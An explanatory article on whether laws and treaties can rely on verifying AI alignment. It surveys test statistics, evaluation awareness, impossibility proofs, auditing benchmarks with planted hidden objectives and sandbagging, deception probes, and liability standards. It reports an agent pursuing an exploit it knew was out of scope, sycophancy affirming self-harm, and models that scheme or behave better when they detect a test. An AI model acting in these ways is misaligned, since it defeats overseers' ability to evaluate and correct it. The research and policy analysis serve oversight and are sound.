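# AI laws and agreements that assume a model's alignment can be verified

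## What would it mean to verify that an AI model is aligned?

An AI model is aligned if its goals and dispositions are those its developers or the law intend, including when nobody is checking. Some recent AI laws, bills and proposed treaties work only if a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government can confirm that a model is aligned, for example that it has no hidden goal or will not deceive the people who oversee it. Many of these texts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which statutes often identify by the amount of computation used to train them. No existing test or inspection method can confirm that a frontier model is aligned.

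A model's alignment is hard to verify partly because developers do not write its behaviour directly. An auditor who wants to know whether an ordinary accounting program rounds in the company's favour can find the line of code a programmer wrote to do the rounding. A language model is a neural network, a set of billions of numbers called weights that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs resemble the examples or earn high scores. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring, but no line in the resulting file states a goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), in which AI scientists set out what their field should work on, says that researchers still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have. In practice, alignment research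 therefore studies whether models behave as intended rather than what their goals are.

### Aligned to what, and confirmed by whom

Researchers use "alignment" for several properties. In the weakest sense that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes, a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, so making a chatbot invent fewer facts counts as aligning it. A law about deception or hidden goals needs a stronger definition, because a model could do all its tasks well and still have a goal its developer never intended.

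Even in the stronger sense, verification needs a target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, so almost any harm can pass for "unintended" unless somebody fixed the target beforehand. Outcomes alone do not show whether a system is aligned, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Courts handle a similar problem in negligence cases by judging conduct on what people could have known at the time. Großmann also argues that human values are too contested and changeable to supply a single target. That objection is strong against a statute that refers to "human values" in general, but much weaker against one that forbids a particular act, such as moving money without authorisation. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified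 objectives under restricted conditions.

"Verification" also means different things in different fields. For engineers, it means showing that a system meets its specification, while "validation" means showing that the specification was the right one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) phrases these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A developer can answer both questions alone. But a regulator or treaty partner usually has reason not to take the developer's word, so in law and diplomacy verification means that someone other than the developer confirms a stated claim is true, using evidence they can check. This differs from evaluation, which measures what a model does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes the same distinction, though it groups the two under one heading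 because legal instruments so often treat them together.

Reading the laws also requires distinguishing a capability, which is something a model is able to do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured propensities such as risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. It found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. A 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why the distinction matters outside the laboratory. Großmann quotes one of the AI agents involved, which noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope and then continued, reasoning that the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. A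 test of hacking skill would have revealed the capability, but not whether an agent would use it after recognizing that it should not.

Testers may also miss a propensity because the behaviour is hidden, meaning that the model shows it under some conditions but not under the ones people observe. This can happen because testers never found the trigger or because the model can distinguish a test from real use.

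### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a developer sells a model that enters a company's invoices, reconciles its bank statements and pays its suppliers. A regulator wants to know that the model will not divert money. The regulator could ask for any of four kinds of claim, which follow in order from easiest to hardest to check.

A process claim is about what the developer did, such as whether it tested the model for fraud before selling it, kept the results, and assigned someone to read them. A checker can verify the claim from documents and interviews, much as a financial auditor does. But the claim can be true even while the model is diverting money, because a developer can follow a sound procedure and still miss the fault.

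A capability claim is about what a model can do, for example, whether it can draw up a false invoice that passes a company's controls. Testers can instruct the model to try, give it tools and several attempts, and submit the results. If one invoice gets through, the testers have shown that the model can do it.

A claim about observed behaviour describes what the model did in given tests, such as how often it took a planted chance to divert money in a simulated company. Another tester with the same set-up can try to reproduce the result. Such claims are clearest when the conditions and the pass mark are exact. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a required accuracy after the tester adds a specified kind of noise to the pictures. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a behavioural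 test measures conduct only under the conditions of the test.

A disposition claim is about what the model would do in conditions nobody has tested. For example, a model might be handling payments when both managers who approve them are away, the account holds ten times the usual sum, and a supplier's email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction to the model. Nobody has tested that combination, and there are too many like it to test them all. A claim that a model is aligned is a disposition claim, because it covers what the model does when nobody is checking. A law that requires verified alignment therefore requires developers to verify the hardest of the four kinds of claim, and even extensive process records are evidence for a different kind.

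### Presence and absence

A single forged invoice proves that the accounts model can forge invoices, but no number of honest ones can prove that it never would. The claim that a model lacks some property is an absence claim, and simple arithmetic shows how much testing can support one.

Suppose testers run 10,000 simulated payments and the model diverts none. If the true rate of diversion is *p*, and each test is an independent draw from the conditions the model will meet in use, the chance of seeing no diversions is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model diverts fewer than about 0.03% of payments. A company that makes a million payments a year could still have about 300 diverted.

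That is the favourable case, because it relies heavily on the assumption of independent draws. Suppose instead that the model diverts money only when an invoice carries one particular eight-letter supplier code. There are about 209 billion such codes, so ten thousand tests with randomly chosen codes would have roughly a one in 21 million chance of including the right one. The model would almost certainly produce the same test results as an honest model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on the general point that a model suppressing a property during evaluation produces the same evidence as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural testing as sufficient to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

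The same problem arises in verifying that a model lacks a capability. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and the worst conduct testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect the extent of GPT-4o's flattery, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

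Some absence claims are easy to verify, though. The company can confirm that the accounts model has no password for the payroll account by reading the list of passwords it has given out, which is complete and readable by anyone. A model's weights are also a complete list, but nobody can yet read them in that way. A mathematical proof could also give certainty, since it can cover every input at once. Großmann collects the theoretical results on this, including a 2026 proof by Agarwal that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple feed-forward network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs. This means that no known method solves every such case efficiently. Agarwal also showed that the question is undecidable for systems that can run any computation, meaning that no general procedure can answer it. These are worst-case results, so it may still be possible to prove a useful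 property of a restricted system, such as an accounts model that can choose only among a fixed set of actions.

### What the checker may see

How much a checker can confirm also depends on what the developer hands over. Auditors and researchers commonly speak of four levels of access.

| What the checker gets | Usual name | In the accounts example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Black-box | Send the model invoices and see what it does with them |
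| Documents | Outside-the-box | Read the training records, source code, logs and the developer's own test results |
| Partial internals | Grey-box | See some of the numbers the model computes on the way to a payment, or train it further on chosen data |
| Full weights | White-box | Examine the whole network and everything it computes |

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats documents as separate from the other three levels, which build on one another, while Seth and Sankarapu put all four on one scale, with documents just above outputs. "Grey-box" is the name most likely to mislead. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses it to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and action records, but not to the model's internals. A statute that granted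 auditors "grey-box access" without defining it could entitle them to that or to what the table describes.

A checker who sees only a model's outputs is in the same position as the tester guessing supplier codes. Charnock, Tlaie, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on how an evaluator elicits behaviour. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are planted triggers much like the supplier code. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third-party access to frontier systems depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access, where outsiders see only outputs. Checking a claim about process requires documents, and checking a claim that a model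 has no hidden goals probably requires its weights. Even the weights would not be enough today. Seth and Sankarapu judge that interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

### How a law comes to depend on verified alignment

A legal text can require the property outright. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw systems that display, among other traits, the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A text can also presume, in a duty or a definition, that somebody can tell whether a model has the property. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act does this by requiring high-risk systems to be robust against attack. Or a text can make permission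 conditional on the property. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

If nobody can verify that a model is aligned, these forms fail in different ways. When a rule demands verification outright, a regulator who reads it strictly cannot approve any model, and one who wants to approve a model has to accept a clean test record in place of proof. When a duty only presumes that someone can tell whether a model is aligned, the failure is harder to see, because the developer files its documents and the authority accepts them without anyone verifying alignment. A conditional permission becomes either an indefinite ban or an argument over whose agreement counts as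 consensus.

Lawyers and computer scientists anticipated part of this problem. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned policymakers that turning terms such as "dangerous capabilities" into workable rules would in some cases not be technically feasible. Seth and Sankarapu have since tried to measure the problem across 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They ask whether an independent party could check the underlying claim, rather than whether a developer can satisfy the letter of a text, which it may do by vouching for itself. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access that a text's accepted evidence assumes and the access that outside evaluators can routinely get. They examine seven cases most closely, and in none of them is the available access enough to check every claim. Their ratings rest partly on judgement, and they checked only four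 of the 21 texts against the primary wording, so any single rating may change once someone reads the text itself.

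## What can present tests and inspection establish?

If a model passes all *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. To derive this, set (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability of seeing no failures, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For the 10,000 simulated payments, the bound was about 3 in 10,000.

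For 3,000 clean trials, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses of the model would produce 10,000 failures. To lower the ceiling to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean trials. Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable depends on how serious they are, since paying a thief is much worse than misdating an invoice.

Trials are often less independent than the calculation requires. A developer who writes 500 scenarios and words each one six ways counts 3,000 trials. If the wording hardly changes what the model does, those trials provide little more evidence than 500 would, and the ceiling is closer to 0.6%.

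### When a model can tell a test from real use

Even this ceiling on the misbehaviour rate holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a fixed rate. Then only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean trials are only as informative as 300, and the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no ceiling. The tester usually does not know which case applies.

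Averaging over more results does not reveal whether a model behaves differently when tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well in tests and never in real use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. A score that weights the two settings equally gives both models 50%. A tester can tell them apart only by scoring test-like and realistic conditions separately and comparing the scores. In the paper's worked example, tests find scheming in 5% of cases, so the model appears to meet a 10% limit. But if being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate outside tests is 25%.

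Current models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Developers have released stronger models since, so 0.89 probably understates what the best models can do now. But the study asked the models directly, so it doesn't show whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

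Evidence from inside the models suggests that some consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In a coding test that gave Claude opportunities for destructive acts such as deleting important files, the text showed signs of test recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations. These percentages depend on how accurately the tool reads the activity. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Mythos 5, had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

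An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. The same project had trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

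### What the impossibility proofs rule out

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It assumes that testers observe behaviour in a finite set of situations, that models can respond to cues correlated with testing, and that at least two possible models behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart. This conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption, so the theorem is mostly an exact statement of what test results leave open. It is useful because it requires anyone who claims to have verified alignment by testing to say which assumption fails for the model in question.

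In a simulation that accompanies the proof, an agent crosses a grid containing lava. The test layouts always have guardrails, and the deployment layouts have them half the time. Across 100,000 runs in each setting, a careful agent failed 0.009% of the tests, and an agent that took risky shortcuts when guardrails were scarce failed 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model was right every time when the instructions used the wording from training, but only 15.9% of the time when they were reworded.

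Another result in the paper gives testers a target. Let *I* be the information a situation gives the model about whether it is a test, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The probability of any given action can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2*I*). If the situation reveals nothing, the two probabilities must be equal. Even guaranteeing a difference of at most ten percentage points requires *I* to be no more than 0.005 nats, and guaranteeing at most 0.1 points requires it to be no more than 0.0000005 nats. When a model can easily spot the tests, the formula places no limit on the difference.

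Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks more broadly whether any procedure could certify alignment over every possible input. An ideal procedure would never pass a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a time that grows manageably with the network's size. Agarwal argues that two separate barriers prevent any procedure from doing all three.

One barrier is computational and rests on the NP-hardness and undecidability results described earlier. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The relevant result for these models is NP-hardness, which rules out a fast general method under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

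The other barrier is that testing provides too little information. Agarwal assumes that alignment covers such a wide range of inputs that, for any finite list of them, an aligned system and one that isn't aligned can give the same outputs on the whole list. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it must give two such systems the same verdict. Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter, θ, that outputs 1 for any input above θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries none of those inputs cannot tell them apart.

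That argument is weaker than it looks against someone who can inspect the system, because anyone who could read θ would immediately know the answer. But in a frontier model, nobody knows which of the billions of numbers to read or how to combine them.

Agarwal's result still allows useful guarantees if one of the three demands is dropped. If speed isn't required, exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou can prove or refute simple properties of modest networks. If a guarantee for a bounded range of inputs is enough, bound propagation can calculate limits on a network's output for the whole range at once. Agarwal tried this on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the intended safe region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network was only 95% accurate, so some of the shortfall may reflect real faults in it. The third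 option is to accept a stated chance of error, as all current alignment evaluations do.

In the accounts example, a developer might prove that a small component blocks every payment above a set amount. A regulator could rely on that proof whatever the model's goals are, as long as no payment can get around the component.

### Auditors against planted behaviours

Nobody has a list of a commercial model's hidden behaviours to check an auditor's findings against. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor who does not know what it is can find it. When Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored it in training. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the one denied access to the data. Because the teams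 also differed in their access to data, that comparison does not show how much the tools themselves helped.

Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, which used models trained to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag". According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), none of ten detection methods, including prompting, inspecting the models' internals and further training, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

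Human teams are scarce, and they cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. These included flattery, inventing citations, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hardcoded answers to programming tests as complete solutions. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using one additional tool and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

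| What the investigator could use | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Holds ordinary conversations and sets the model's instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion | A helper program writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling | A helper program gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling | A helper program supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
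| Chat and Petri | Another auditing program supplies transcripts of its own tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not examine the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest group, which combined that training with behaviours planted through conversations, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

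The trouble was partly that the investigator misused good evidence. For the model that hardcoded test answers, one inspection tool pointed to internal features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The task is easier than a real audit because the investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour to find. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with nothing planted in it, which a regulator would also need to know.

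*Pando* (2026), a benchmark that plants known decision rules in models, found that when the models explained themselves faithfully, prompting matched or beat every method that used their internals.

Probes for deception have performed much better. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using examples labelled honest or deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes scored AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

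Even that error rate produces many false alarms at scale. If the accounts model handles a million payments and deceives its overseers in 100 of them, such a probe would flag nearly all 100, along with about 10,000 honest payments. The probe could be an excellent way to choose which payments a person should review, but it would not show that a model never deceives. Its accuracy could also fall if natural deception looked different from the labelled examples.

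### From planted behaviours to natural ones

The same worry applies to all the auditing experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may plant a behaviour by changing a small, readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour in a model affects whether inspection detects it. They gave small models harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models in each family showed their quirk about equally often. The success of four inspection techniques still varied widely with the method. Quirks were often harder to find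 when mixed into the model's original training, which is closer to how natural behaviours arise, and harder still when a model had learned them from another model's outputs. The models had about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown, but a high score on one set of planted behaviours does not establish a detection rate for natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether the gains from tools in tests with planted behaviours carry over to other settings.

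### Twenty-one instruments and the access they presume

Many of these experiments also relied on access to a model's weights or internal activity, which outside checkers of commercial models rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu's audit-gap ratings show how much this lack of access limits each of their 21 instruments.

For each instrument, they noted what a developer must show, what would have to be true of the model, what evidence the text accepts, and how much access that evidence assumes. They compared the assumed access with the most that four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if the evaluators' access was enough, amber if a secure arrangement with the developer could close the gap, and red if checkers did not yet have the necessary access at scale.

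Sixteen of the 21 are amber. Three are red: a group of articles in the EU AI Act on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it. A United Nations resolution has no rating. Only Singapore's testing framework is partly green, because much of what it covers, such as bias or robustness against specified inputs, has a defined measurement.

The individual colours deserve caution because Seth and Sankarapu relied partly on judgement and mostly on secondary sources, and because the ratings are inconsistent in places. SB 53 is red and South Korea's AI Basic Act is amber, although both entries list the same accepted evidence: behavioural tests and documents. The SB 53 rating seems to depend on what its claims would require rather than on what evidence the law accepts. Seth and Sankarapu also count four red rows in the text where the table has three, apparently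 because they count SB 1047 twice.

Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company, and recommend that audits include more interpretability evidence. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the coding, and they invite others to do so.

The five most debatable amber rows were moved to green for claims that are easy to test, to see how much the conclusion depends on disputed ratings. Even then, 17 of the 21 instruments had at least one kind of claim that checkers could not verify with the access available. The general finding is more secure than any single rating because it rests mainly on the difficulty of proving that a model lacks a hidden property.

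### Is auditing improving fast enough?

The technical part of this gap is arguably closing. Shenoy and colleagues trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. With this "introspection adapter", an investigator succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the best rival tool in their comparison. The adapter also gave some evidence of sandbagging in the models that had defeated earlier methods. With the adapter, 33% of responses from those models described sandbagging, compared with 15.8% from comparable models that did not sandbag. In a separate series of models, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 77.3% as size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

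The adapter revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours in a copy of the model whose hidden objective was to exploit its scoring, but never the objective that connected them. It also did worse on behaviours that were already in the base model before the researchers trained the adapter. In two such cases, it reported the behaviour in 8–10% of responses, compared with 22–26% when the behaviour was introduced later. An auditor of a newly trained frontier model is likely to be looking for behaviours that predate the adapter.

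*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that has had some success in detecting natural behaviours. It trains a model briefly on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small fraction of the model's adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up more readily. Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of its numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims that full training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive earlier search had found in this model. The auditor does not need to know what triggers a behaviour, but must think of the behaviour to test for it. Kane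 and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Better investigator models should help as well. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as its investigator, and many of the investigator's failures came from reasoning badly about evidence it already had. Today's best models would probably do better. But the models under audit are also improving, and a more capable model may be better at recognising an audit.

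Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that audits never raise a false alarm. An audit that finds 59% of hidden behaviours lowers the chance that a cleared model has one from 10% to about 4.4%. An audit that finds 95% lowers it to about 0.6%, and a regulator might reasonably accept that risk for many products. But nobody can do this calculation for a real model yet, because we don't know how many frontier models have hidden behaviours that arise naturally, or how often audits would find them.

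## How much proof do different legal standards demand?

Nobody can yet say how likely a tested frontier model is to have a hidden behaviour, so a law on such models has to settle who bears the risk that the tests missed one. Drafters can choose among several established standards, some of which require the developer to persuade somebody before release that the model is safe enough, while others allow release and leave a court to judge the developer's responsibility after harm occurs.

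Suppose the developer of the accounts model runs every known test, finds no problems and releases it. A year later, the model tells a customer's finance director that it has confirmed a supplier's new bank details by telephone. It made no call, the account belongs to a thief, and the customer loses $40 million. Assume for now that each standard applies to the developer and covers financial losses.

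| Standard | Who must show what, and to whom | When | Is the developer liable for the $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The developer shows a certifier that the model meets a written specification | Before release | Usually not, if the model met the specification |
| Reasonable assurance | An auditor gathers enough evidence to report, with high confidence, that the developer's claim is true | Before release or at set intervals | Usually not, if the audit was sound |
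| Safety case | The developer convinces a regulator that the model is safe enough for a stated use | Before release | Usually not, if the regulator accepted an honest case |
| Reasonable care | The customer shows a court that the developer omitted a sensible precaution | After harm | Not for its testing, but perhaps for another omission |
| State of the art | The developer shows a regulator or court that it matched the best acknowledged practice | Before release or after harm | No |
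| Strict liability | The customer shows a court that the model caused the loss and, in product law, that it was defective | After harm | Yes |

### Persuading someone before release

A certifier checks whether a product meets a written specification. A laboratory that certifies electric kettles, for example, measures how much current leaks to the casing and compares the result with a limit. This works because the people who wrote the specification knew what the danger was and how to measure it. The EU's harmonised standards are meant to serve as the specification for high-risk AI systems.

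When a property has no accepted test, a specification can leave it out, replace it with something measurable (such as hours of red-teaming), or require it, which makes the certificate unobtainable. The accounts model could therefore hold a valid certificate that covers invoice errors and a list of known attacks but not deception.

A certificate does not automatically defeat the customer's lawsuit. In American product law, compliance with a safety regulation normally counts in the manufacturer's favour without deciding the case. But Congress can give approval more force. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. An AI statute with the same effect would bar the customer's claim because the model had passed tests that cannot establish alignment.

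Reasonable assurance comes from financial auditing. An auditor who signs a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to influence the people who rely on them. Auditing standards describe this as a high level of confidence but not an absolute one. Auditors often plan their work with a simple formula:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

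Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss an existing misstatement. If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and thinks there is a 10% chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement, detection risk can be at most 50%.

For a frontier model, both inputs to the formula would still be guesses. Accountants know from long experience how companies falsify their books, and they can check a payment against a bank statement that somebody else produced. An auditor of a model has no independent record of the model's goals to compare with the developer's claim.

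Accountants also offer a weaker grade called limited assurance, for which the practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is false. An auditor could honestly sign such a statement after a clean set of tests for hidden goals. A statute that demands reasonable assurance of alignment demands more than the auditor can give, so the wording of these bills matters. In California's SB 1047, for example, the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Even in finance, the later discovery of a fraud does not by itself show that the audit was deficient. The developer of the accounts model could likewise argue that the later discovery of a hidden goal does not by itself discredit its auditor's work.

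A safety case gives the developer more freedom in how to make its argument, but the developer still bears the burden of persuasion. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to identify the major hazards, explain how it controls them and get the regulator's acceptance before it starts work.

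This flexibility matters when no accepted test of alignment exists, because the developer can make its case without arguing that the model is aligned. For example, it could show that a separate program places and records every confirmation call and blocks the payment if the supplier doesn't confirm. The regulator can check that program, which would have prevented the $40 million loss however deceptive the model was. If the developer has no such control and relies on the model's honesty, a careful regulator should reject the case.

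Regulators and their advisers are not always careful. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared and checked its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A long record of safe flights had encouraged that assumption, and a long record of clean tests might encourage the same assumption about an AI model.

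### Judging the developer after harm

Under a reasonable-care standard, the developer can release the model without anyone's permission. To recover a loss, the customer has to prove that the developer owed the customer a duty, did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and so caused the loss. In practice, the customer has to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Legislators can also write such a duty into a statute and let a public authority enforce it, as a Senate draft on AI would.

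Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* should be the reduction. Suppose the program for recording calls would have cost the developer $150,000 and would have cut the chance of a $40 million loss from 1% to 0.1%. The expected saving is 0.009 × $40 million, or $360,000, which is more than the program's cost, so leaving it out was careless by this test.

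The customer cannot do the same calculation for "verify that the model is aligned", because no one can take that precaution, however much they spend. The developer therefore wins on testing, where it did everything known, but may lose on the missing program. It may also lose if it knew that its tests could not rule out deception and failed to warn customers. The customer could also argue that releasing the model at all was careless, but courts usually examine how carefully a defendant carried on an activity rather than whether it should have done so at all.

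State-of-the-art rules compare the developer with the best acknowledged practice instead of with an ordinary reasonable firm. This makes them stricter where good techniques exist but some firms don't use them. If even the best practice cannot detect a hidden disposition, a developer that follows it still complies, so the developer of the accounts model is not liable.

Small differences in wording can reverse this result. German law distinguishes the state of the art from the "state of science and technology", the standard used in its nuclear legislation. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained that the authority must refuse a licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. Under a rule of that kind, the lack of a test for deception could keep the accounts model off the market, whereas under an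 ordinary state-of-the-art rule it excuses the developer.

Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock normally pays for the damage its explosions cause, however careful it was. If a statute treated the release of frontier models the same way, the customer would recover the $40 million without having to show what any test could have found. Because the developer would pay for harm its tests missed, it would have a financial reason to look for better tests.

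Existing strict product liability law would help this customer less than its name suggests. American courts generally do not apply it to purely financial losses. They also often require a plaintiff who challenges a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative was available, which reopens much of the argument about whether the developer took enough care. The customer might do better by alleging a manufacturing defect, which exists when a product departs from its intended design even if the maker took all possible care. A misaligned model fits that definition well because its dispositions are not the ones its developer intended. But manufacturing defects usually affect individual items, and every copy of the accounts model is the same. Developers also dispute whether chatbots are products at all. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that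 ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The EU settled the last point in its 2024 product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a company that has lost only money cannot. The directive also lets member states keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Hidden dispositions seem to fit that defence, but a claimant could cite a 1995 German decision about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a fine crack. The Federal Court of Justice refused the defence because manufacturers knew that bottles could have such cracks, even if they could not find the crack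 in a particular bottle. Developers likewise know that models sometimes deceive people, though it is unclear whether a court would accept the comparison.

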